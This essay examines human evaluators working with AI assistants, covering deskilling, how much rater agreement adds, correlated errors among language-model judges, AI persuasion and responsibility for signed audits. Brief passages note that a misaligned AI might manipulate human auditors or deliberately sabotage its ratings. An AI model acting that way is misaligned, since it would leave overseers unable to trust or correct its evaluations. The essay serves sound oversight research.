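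The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft held up fairly well, but their thinking skills held up less well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. His team suggests that how well pilots keep these skills may depend on how mentally involved they stay while the automation is flying. The aviation news outlet AIN (2014) reports that some pilots let their thoughts drift during that time.

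The experiment compared levels of automation and did not compare the same pilots before and after years of using it, so pilots who struggled without the map may have lost the skill or never been very good at it. The finding about manual control is also disputed. Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate, and the Polish researchers, in their reply to the letters, cite other aviation research in which automation weakened pilots' manual skills.

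For evaluators, the thinking skills matter most, since rating and auditing involve almost no physical skill. An auditor has to keep track in her head of what she has tested, how the system responded and what she hasn't tried yet. If a dashboard always does this for her, she may struggle without it as much as the pilots did without their map.

### The argument from calculators

Most people who use calculators have become slower at long division, and few of them mind. If an AI tool is always there, one could argue, it doesn't matter whether evaluators can manage without it. The argument needs at least three premises:

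1. The tool stays available whenever there is work to do.
2. Its errors are rare, or easy to see.
3. Nobody has to judge the tool itself.

Some evidence suggests that using tools need not weaken skills. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this could be because healthier people use more technology. And students with calculators were still in mathematics lessons, whereas a rater with a quota may have no teacher and no time to practise. Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that AI might be different because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over the reasoning itself.

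The first premise is often true of raters, because the sentences can usually wait if the tool is down for an afternoon. The premise is less certain over several years, since the company may withdraw the tool or change its model.

The second premise is false for current fact-checking tools. The tool in the Google DeepMind study was wrong about one sentence in eight, and its wrong verdicts looked just like its right ones. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A calculator's internal errors are extremely rare, and someone who has kept a rough sense of numbers may notice when pressing a wrong key makes the answer ten times too big. So even with calculators, the argument assumes that people retain part of the skill.

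The third premise fails for anyone whose job is to evaluate AI. Someone has to produce the reference labels used to measure the tool's accuracy, and those labels can't come from the tool itself. If the system under evaluation is a new version of the model inside the tool, the two may share blind spots, and an auditor who can't find failures without the tool has no independent way to discover them. But a company might need only a few people who can judge without AI. It could let the others rely on the tool, as long as those few get enough practice and the company knows who they are.

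The argument also depends on a fourth, rarely stated premise, that a person with the tool does at least as well as she did alone. In the Polish study, doctors with the AI found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Even so, the study gives no reason to think that leaving the AI on every day would have made the doctors better than they were before. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre nevertheless took the study to indicate that AI still finds more cancers overall, and imagined someone asking who cares about deskilling in that case.

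Some skill losses are harmless, even for evaluators. Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "skill reallocation" for cases where a reliable tool takes over part of a job and people turn their attention to the rest. Doctors might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or misleading. A rater could likewise forget how to format a search query without harm, but she still needs to be able to tell whether a source supports a claim so that she can notice when the tool is wrong.

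### Remedies and their costs

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar "AI-off practice" for doctors and want hospitals to separately measure performance with and without AI.

The extra mistakes that raters make when they practise without AI are easy to estimate. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 sentences a month and is right 88% of the time with her tool and 75% without it. If she judges a tenth of them alone, she will make about 13 more mistakes a month. Her employer can avoid most of these by showing her the tool's verdict afterwards and letting her reconsider, which takes more time but also gives her some feedback. In medicine, patients can be harmed when a doctor working without AI for practice misses a growth.

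Nobody knows how much unassisted work is enough to maintain skill. In the second period of the Polish study, 47% of the examinations took place without AI, far more than most employers would consider, and detection in those examinations still fell. If the AI caused that fall, working without it part of the time is not enough by itself. Doctors may also need feedback, since a doctor who overlooks a growth doesn't usually find out.

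Practice on artificial cases can supply that feedback. Bainbridge proposed simulators for skills that operators can't practise on the job, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She therefore wanted training to teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults. Auditors could similarly practise on a chatbot with planted failures, which the trainer reveals at the end. Someone would have to build the chatbot and keep replacing the failures, because auditors will remember them. Bainbridge also noted that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

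An employer can also hide test cases with known answers among the ordinary work. Cases done with the tool off measure what the rater can do alone, while cases where the tool gives a planted wrong verdict measure whether the rater catches its mistakes. Planted errors may also keep the rater alert, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people with computer help did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A rater who expects planted errors may also start to reject good advice.

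Hidden cases also give only a rough estimate of one person's skill. If a rater catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with reasonable certainty takes about 290 planted errors before the fall and another 290 after. If one case in twenty is planted, she has to judge about 5,800 cases in each period. An employer can monitor a team of thirty within a few days' work by pooling their results, but it would take months to find out whether one rater has lost her skill.

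## How far an assisted verdict can be trusted

Anyone acting on an assisted verdict needs to know how likely it is to be right. They may also want to know whether the human's agreement makes the AI's verdict more likely to be right. An organisation can estimate how often assisted verdicts are right by comparing past ones with reference labels. It is harder to establish how much the human's agreement adds, because that depends on how independently she reached it.

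### What agreement adds

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a rater who hasn't seen its verdicts is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 62% of cases. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56/62).

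Now suppose she sees the AI's verdict first, copies it 60% of the time and judges independently the other 40%.

| | AI right (0.80 of cases) | AI wrong (0.20 of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| How often she agrees with it | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72 |
| Share of all cases | 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704 | 0.20 × 0.72 = 0.144 |

She and the AI now agree in 84.8% of cases. When they agree, the verdict is right about 83% of the time (0.704/0.848), only three percentage points more often than the AI alone. If she copied every AI verdict, their agreed verdicts would be no more accurate than the AI's own.

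The same calculation works for any rater. If a is again the AI's accuracy, and R and W are the rater's accuracy where it is right and where it is wrong, then

P(right, given agreement) = aR / (aR + (1 − a)(1 − W))

A rater's agreement with the AI is informative to the extent that she agrees more often when it is right (R) than when it is wrong (1 − W). Copying the AI makes her agreement less informative because it brings those two rates closer together.

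The example assumes that the AI's accuracy and the rater's don't depend on which of the two answers is correct, and that she copies the AI on a random set of cases. It also assumes that the mistakes they make when working separately are unrelated, which is doubtful because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half the cases are easy, with the AI right on 95% and the rater on 90%, and half are hard, with the AI right on 65% and the rater on 50%. The averages are still 80% and 70%, but an agreed verdict is now right only 87% of the time.

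Real errors do overlap in this way. In the final test by Xu and colleagues, which covered eight of their nine sources, the AI was wrong on 31% of items and the raters' majority was right on half of all items. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15% of items, but this happened on 8.9%.

The formula also applies to the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, using the sentences on which the AI was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time. By a rough calculation from the published figures, when an unaided rater's verdict matched the AI's, it was right about 74% of the time. The figure was about 77% for raters who saw only quotations, not the AI's verdict. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts agreed with the AI more often than the others did, but when they agreed, they were right only about 71% of the time.

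### An assistant related to the model it checks

The rater's independence from her assistant matters, but so does the assistant's independence from the system it checks. If the assistant and the system are built on the same model or similar ones, the assistant may fail to notice the system's mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 sentences, of which 200 are false. An unrelated assistant catches 80% of the false sentences and passes the other 40. A related assistant would have made half of the chatbot's mistakes itself, so it passes those 100 false sentences. It catches 80% of the remaining 100 and passes 20, for a total of 120. The table shows how many false sentences both the assistant and the rater approve.

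| | Rater judges independently | Rater copies 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated assistant | 12 | 29 |
| Related assistant | 36 | 86 |

With a related assistant and a rater who often copies, 86 of the 200 false sentences pass both checks. The rater's errors may make this worse, since language models learn many misconceptions from human-written text and she may believe some of them too. The assistant's accuracy score would not reveal the problem if the developers had measured it on a different chatbot's output.

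In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. An older assistant that checks a newer, better model could make both kinds of error.

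In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

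### How often language models make the same mistakes

To measure how similar two models are, researchers have to allow for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore use a score of the form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

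Across 130 models, this score rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues instead looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of that difference is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

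*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found similar results. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%.

Researchers can also express shared error as a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err on the same cases, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

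n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine votes about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they differed from the majority of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time, whereas with unrelated errors they would have done so about 0.02% of the time. The ambiguity of some sentences can't fully explain this, because the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

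Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well more recent models chose the better of two replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing an assistant from a different company may therefore do little to make it independent of the model it checks.

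Mistakes in the reference labels could inflate that correlation. If ten of the 400 pairs were mislabeled, three accurate models would all appear to get those ten wrong, and each model had only about 30 errors in total. Hossain and colleagues found that random label mistakes made little difference, but they tested this on ten smaller judges, which got more than a third of the pairs wrong and so had many more errors to compare.

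### Critiques that convince

An assistant can also make a rater's verdict less independent by persuading her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses.

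The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

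These results suggest that a long critique could persuade an evaluator whether or not it is correct. Such persuasion would raise R and lower W in the formula, as copying does. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might try to influence human auditors' judgements. A developer could also cause the problem accidentally by rewarding a critique model for how often evaluators accept its points.

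The evidence is indirect, because the participants were giving opinions on policy, not checking claims. A rater can look claims up and knows she is supposed to. But the raters in the fact-checking experiment took about four minutes per sentence, too little time to check 37 claims. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That would help little in an evaluation, where the rater submits her verdict within minutes.

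Designers could limit a critique to a few points and link each one to a quotation. Shorter messages made the AI less persuasive in the experiment, but participants didn't have to reach a correct verdict, so it is unclear whether shorter critiques would make evaluators more accurate. A strict limit might also cause a critique to omit real faults.

### Trust that matches the tool

Advice about using such tools often recommends calibrated trust, an idea that Jain and colleagues take from Lee and See (2004). Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. A person trusts an 80%-accurate tool too much if they assume it is always right, and too little if they assume it is no better than chance.

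A rater's trust can match a tool's average accuracy and still be too high or too low for most individual cases. The fact-checking AI was right on 88% of all sentences. A rater who gave every verdict 88% credence would trust it too much on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, since it was right on only 60.5% of them, and slightly too little on the rest, where it was right about 92% of the time. To do better, she needs some indication of which group a sentence belongs to. People may also misjudge a tool's average accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people relied too much on highly capable AI agents and too little on less capable ones.

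Schoeffer and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A rater may copy answers from a tool she distrusts because her quota leaves no time to check them, or check answers from a tool she trusts because a mistake would have serious consequences. A survey of raters' trust therefore can't show how much their verdicts depend on the tool.

Calibrated trust doesn't make a rater's agreement informative either. In the worked example, when the independent rater and the AI disagree, the AI is right 0.24/0.38, or 63%, of the time. If she can't tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong, she will be most accurate if she always defers to it. Her trust would be perfectly calibrated and her verdicts would be right 80% of the time, but her agreement would provide no evidence beyond the AI's own verdict.

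### Why accuracy may matter more than independence

An organisation could reasonably accept that outcome. The independent rater is right 70% of the time, the rater who copies 60% of the AI's verdicts 76%, and the AI alone 80%. If the organisation needs one verdict per case and will act on it immediately, it should prefer the most accurate one, even if little independent thought went into it. On the material Xu and colleagues used, the AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than the raters' majority vote, so insisting on independent human verdicts would have produced many more mistakes.

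Panels of AI judges sometimes show the same trade-off. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models' errors had little in common with those of smaller, older models. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, while the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate than they were, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

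Unassisted people also make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which is more than the models. The fact-checking raters showed a similar overlap. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and each sentence had about 5.5 ratings. With five independent votes of that quality, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, and with three, 84%. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time. (Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate", which may account for a little of the gap.) Raters who search for the same sentence probably find the same misleading page. It would therefore be unfair to compare assisted verdicts with fully independent human judgement, because unassisted raters aren't fully independent either.

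Still, independence is valuable if the organisation acts on disagreements. Suppose it sends them to an expert who is right 90% of the time. With the independent rater, the expert sees 38% of cases and final accuracy rises to 90%. With the rater who copies, the expert sees 15% of cases and final accuracy is 84%. Whether the extra six percentage points justify more than twice as much expert time depends on how serious a mistake would be.

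The argument for accuracy also assumes that the AI will keep performing as it did on the test cases. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved even if AI raters become better overall, because an AI may be unexpectedly weak at particular problems, people have to say what they want in new situations, and a future AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Test results may not reveal any of these problems. People have some chance of noticing them if they judge independently, but almost none if they copy the AI.

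### What to disclose

The raters in the table below each handle 1,000 cases with the same tool, and "a human reviewed every verdict" could be true of all of them. The third rater, a new example, is better at choosing which of the tool's verdicts to change.

| | Judges independently | Copies 60% of the time | Changes verdicts selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool's own accuracy** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
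| **Rater's accuracy where the tool was wrong** | 70% | 28% | 50% |
| **Share of the tool's verdicts changed** | 38% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Mistakes corrected | 140 | 56 | 100 |
| Mistakes introduced | 240 | 96 | 52 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 76% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when rater and tool agree | 90% | 83% | 88% |

Anyone who publishes an assisted evaluation should disclose at least the figures in the three bold rows, because for yes-or-no verdicts readers can calculate the rest from them. For the rater who copies, the tool was wrong on 200 of the 1,000 cases, and she corrected 28% of those, or 56. She changed 152 verdicts, so the other 96 changes introduced mistakes. Her final accuracy is therefore 800 + 56 − 96, or 760 out of 1,000.

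None of the three figures is enough by itself to show how far an assisted verdict can be trusted. Two of the raters change the same share of the tool's verdicts, but one makes the results worse than the tool's and the other makes them better. A rater who changes few verdicts may not be checking them, or the tool may rarely need correcting.

The rate of changes is the easiest figure to collect because software can log it for every case. Auditors can also track changes to drafts, as Park and colleagues did when they counted how many AI-written reports the students submitted unedited. The other two figures require reference labels, and raters' accuracy on cases the tool got wrong becomes harder to measure as the tool improves. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 1,000 labelled cases include only about 50 of its mistakes, and an estimate based on 50 cases can easily be off by 14 points in either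 direction. Evaluators should publish that margin with the figure. They should also state whether raters saw the tool's verdict before giving their own, and whether the tool shares a developer or an underlying model with the system it checked.

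## Who is responsible for an assisted verdict

Error rates help people decide how far to trust an assisted verdict. When a verdict is wrong and someone gets hurt, people also ask who should answer for it. The person who signed it is the easiest to find, but may have had little influence over its content.

### An auditor signs a report

Nadia, a hypothetical auditor, is checking a shopping chatbot before its release. An AI agent has already held 2,000 test conversations with the chatbot and drafted a report listing eleven failures. After checking those eleven, Nadia has four hours left. At two minutes per conversation, she can read another 120. Reading all 2,000 would take about 67 hours.

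In one of the conversations, the chatbot recommended a herbal supplement to a shopper who had mentioned taking blood thinners, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. The agent did not flag this reply, and the draft contains no sign of it. Nadia picks her 120 conversations at random, so she has a 6% chance of seeing it. She doesn't see it and signs the report. After the release, a customer follows the same advice and ends up in hospital.

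Whether Nadia is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means. She is causally responsible if her signature helped lead to the harm, which it did if the company would have held the chatbot back without it. The agent's omission and her manager's decision to give her four hours also contributed. But people can cause harm without deserving blame, like a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van.

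Moral responsibility here concerns whether Nadia deserves blame. Professional responsibility comes from the duties of her role. Her employer can require her to explain the report, or stop her from signing others, without deciding that she is a bad person. Legal responsibility concerns whether a court or regulator can punish her or make someone pay. The company might owe the customer compensation even if nobody there was careless. Nadia could also deserve blame for signing carelessly even if, by luck, no customer was hurt.

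### The argument that she is not to blame

The argument in Nadia's defence concerns moral responsibility, and runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known about it.
2. Nadia had no real control over whether the report included the dangerous reply, and she could not realistically have known about it.
3. She therefore doesn't deserve blame for the omission.
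4. The blame falls on someone else, or on no one.

The first premise follows the common view that responsible people can recognise moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) also adopts this view. Some conditions, such as extreme immaturity, exempt a person from responsibility, while others, such as an honest mistake or coercion, excuse a particular act. Nadia's defence is an excuse, since she accepts that she can be responsible for things in general.

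As it stands, the premise excuses too much. A driver who falls asleep can't control the car when it crashes, but he could have chosen not to drive after a night without sleep. Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. If the developer had warned that the agent often overlooks dangerous combinations of medicines, and Nadia hadn't bothered to read the warning, her ignorance would not excuse her. The premise therefore has to cover what she could have done and learned earlier.

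The second premise depends on how Nadia used her four hours. Suppose the company had sorted the conversations by subject, and 200 of them were about health. If she had read 120 of those, her chance of seeing the reply would have been 60%. An auditor who knows that bad health advice is the most serious risk, and still reads at random, has a much weaker excuse. But in the original case the conversations were unsorted, so Nadia couldn't choose to read the health ones.

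Nadia also had full control over what she signed. She couldn't know that the report had left out this reply, but she did know that she had read only a small part of the evidence. If she signed a statement that she had reviewed all the conversations, it was false, and she could have known that without reading any more of them. She can therefore deserve blame for the false assurance even if she deserves none for missing the reply.

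Repetition weakens the auditor's excuse further. If she signs fifty such reports a year and one in twenty misses something serious, she should expect two or three misses a year, although she can't tell which reports contain them. A manager of thirty such auditors should expect about 75. Neither can honestly claim to be surprised that misses happen, and the manager has more power to change how the audits work.

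### Replies to the argument

Nadia accepted the role of auditor, and presumably the pay, so she has a duty to do the work carefully and explain it afterwards. But accepting the role can't make her blameworthy for failing to do the impossible. Similarly, a lifeguard who agrees to watch ten miles of beach alone isn't at fault for failing to reach a swimmer nine miles away, though she may be at fault for letting swimmers believe the whole beach is guarded.

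Nadia's responsibility also depends on how freely she accepted the tool. Telakivi and colleagues think that moral judgements about a user of such technology depend partly on whether she chose it knowing the risks. They add that a technology becomes harder to avoid as more of society relies on it. An auditor who asked for the drafting agent is in a different position from one whose employer required it.

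She could have refused to sign. How much she is to blame for signing depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused, and on whether refusing would have protected the customer. If she would have lost her job and a colleague would have signed within the hour, the customer would have been no safer. But she may have been able to write, at less risk to herself, that she had checked the eleven listed failures and a random 120 of the other conversations. Readers of the report could then have decided whether that was enough. If the company's software offered only an "approve" button, whoever specified it prevented her from doing this.

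The same two conditions that help to excuse Nadia count against her manager. He decided how long she would have, and he could easily have worked out that four hours was enough to cover only about 6% of the conversations. Whoever bought the tool could have asked how often it misses serious failures, and its developer could have published the answer. If years of approving drafts have weakened her ability to find failures herself, the people who arranged her work that way are partly responsible for that too.

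Their share of the responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce hers. If two people each carelessly leave a gate open and the dog escapes, both are to blame, and neither can use the other as an excuse. It may also be that no one is to blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) describe a dispute about this in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. Many philosophers argue that AI creates a responsibility "gap", in which it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for a system's output. Others argue that existing standards can trace responsibility back to the people who design and control the system.

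In Nadia's case there seems to be little gap in responsibility, because her manager had the control and knowledge that she lacked. There would be one if she had had plenty of time, the developer had tested the tool well and published its weaknesses, and the reply had still passed her review. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, but the customer could still have a fair claim to compensation, which is one reason to distinguish legal from moral responsibility.

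### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame Nadia before anyone has examined these arguments. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it from a different tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Investigators later learned that a clogged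 filter had caused trouble for weeks and that the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that a story about their mistakes leaves out the people who designed the control room, set the maintenance routine and failed to enforce the standards.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it to regain speed. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The manufacturer already knew these sensors could ice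 up and had begun replacing them, but the ones on this plane had not yet been replaced.

Elish argues that the certification of autopilots makes this kind of blame almost automatic. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Failures in the interaction between pilot and machine are classed as neither pilot error nor machine failure, so officially only the pilot can have failed. An audit tool could create the same problem if its developer promises only a "draft for human review", because any omission would then count as a failure of the review.

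Operators are not always blamed for accidents with automated systems. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. A software fault made it display a message that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the technician delivered another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and because the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain.

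Nadia differs from those technicians because she had the conversation in her files, even though the draft gave her no sign of the missing reply. After the customer's accident, anyone can find the conversation in seconds by searching for "blood thinners". Nadia would have had to think of that danger herself, among thousands of others. People who already know what to look for may underestimate how hard this was and conclude that she didn't look. If so, keeping complete records makes it easier to blame the auditor as well as to verify the audit.

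Elish's account of the "moral crumple zone" is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The term also assumes that operators get more blame than they deserve, which someone has to establish separately in each case.

Elish's example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 shows why. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Yet within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. However, reports emerged that the driver may have been streaming a television programme at the time. If she was, she neglected something she could easily have done, so she deserved some of the blame, even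 if the public gave her too much. An auditor who spends her four hours on something else and then signs is in the same position.

### Blame without credit

Suppose the agent had flagged the dangerous reply. Nadia would have done the same work and signed the draft unchanged, and the company would have fixed the fault before anyone got hurt. Few people would say she deserved much credit for finding it.

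Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that this difference between credit and blame is built into ordinary standards of responsibility. Negligence or recklessness is enough for blame, even without intent to harm. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, as Nyholm's test of enhancement also did. AI reduces the need for these, but it doesn't make carelessness any more acceptable.

Someone can deserve blame for an error where she would deserve no credit for a success, whether or not AI is involved. This is normal wherever a person has a duty to take care and most of her work consists of doing what that duty requires. A pharmacist earns no special praise for handing over the right pills for the thousandth time, but she deserves blame if she hands over the wrong ones because she didn't read the label.

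Because of the asymmetry, negligence is enough for blame, but an auditor who does everything she reasonably can in four hours hasn't been negligent. If Nadia does this and describes her checks honestly, she deserves no blame for the miss and little credit for the catch, so the two cases are symmetrical.

The asymmetry does apply to a colleague who signs every draft without reading it. He earns no credit when a draft is good, and people blame him when it is bad. But he was just as careless with the good drafts, which he was lucky to get. If blame depends on conduct, he deserves it for all of them. Part of the apparent asymmetry therefore arises because people look at how he worked only after a bad outcome.

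An auditor can still earn credit for what she adds to the draft. If Nadia notices that one of the eleven listed failures is a false alarm, or thinks of a danger the agent never tested, she has shown the skill and effort that credit requires.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect AI to move many people into supervising its work, and warn of "achievement gaps", meaning good results for which no worker can claim credit. Evaluators may feel this lack of credit more than most. An auditor who is punished for every miss and gets no credit for what she catches has a reason to report every doubtful reply as a failure. That protects her, but the readers of her reports then have to sort out the false alarms. An employer could counter this by recording the tool's mistakes that each auditor corrects, as well as those she misses.

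The paper is a short philosophical commentary and reports no experiment. It shows that blame and credit have different conditions, but not how strictly managers, courts or the public apply them.

### How a tool can widen or narrow responsibility

AI tools may also affect whether someone can deserve blame or credit at all. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether "AI-extenders", tools that do part of a person's thinking, have this effect. They count a person as a moral agent, someone others can properly hold responsible, if that person can make free choices, can work out what they ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the answer.

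In one of the paper's thought experiments, Riku struggles to read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices lets him take people's feelings into account. The helmet makes him responsible for how he treats people in situations where he was not responsible before.

An audit tool can likewise increase its user's responsibility, on a smaller scale. If the agent flags the reply about blood thinners and Nadia deletes the flag to keep the report short, she deserves blame for the harm that she wouldn't have deserved if nobody had told her about the reply. Users have fewer excuses when a tool is better at finding failures. In the Los Angeles court study, a reviewer who ignored a correct warning from the assistant would have less excuse than one who overlooked the same defect in 55 pages.

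Other tools in the thought experiments have the opposite effect. Jari's memory device gives him vivid memories of events that never happened, so he bases his moral decisions on false beliefs. Reko uses an assistant to plan his busy days until his choices come from the device rather than him. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that neither man can be judged as before.

Like Jari, Nadia may be reasoning soundly from a false picture, which in her case comes from the draft. She would resemble Reko if she had approved so many drafts that she no longer asked herself whether to approve them. But unlike Jari and Reko, she still has all the abilities a moral agent needs, and lacks only time and information. A poor tool may excuse her on this occasion, but she is still a responsible person at work. Most of the devices in the paper are also hypothetical, so it describes how tools could affect responsibility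 but gives no evidence that present audit tools do.

Telakivi and colleagues treat Riku's helmet as part of the agent, but they treat the devices that harm Jari and Reko as outside forces that suppress an agent. They reason that whatever supplies the abilities a moral agent needs belongs to that agent. A critic could object that this is too convenient. If Nadia gets credit for the failures that the drafting agent finds, it seems unfair for her to disown the ones it misses.

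The paper itself reports a way around this objection. Other philosophers have pointed out that the main questions about responsibility stay the same whether such a device is considered part of the person or an outside influence. That seems right for Nadia, because what she deserves depends on how much time she had, what warnings she received and what she claimed to have checked, whether or not the device counts as part of her mind.

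### What the rules require

Many rules avoid these arguments by specifying in advance who is responsible for a result. Under US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish notes that this rule has stayed the same for decades and that courts have consistently upheld it, although autopilots now do much of the flying.

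Scientific publishing has a similar rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that authors approve the final text and be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that a language model can't be accountable in this way, and report that *Nature* and *Science* don't accept one as an author. The human authors therefore answer for any sentences an AI wrote. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also recommend that authors state whether and how they used a model, partly so that whoever checks the text knows where to take extra care.

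If a rule makes one named person responsible, anyone who is harmed knows whom to ask, and the person who signs has a reason to check. But the rule applies even if she lacked the means to check properly, so she can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by also placing duties on the people who build the tool and organise the work.

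The European Union's AI Act does some of this for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the amended text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
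- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely.

The article qualifies all five with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, it also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

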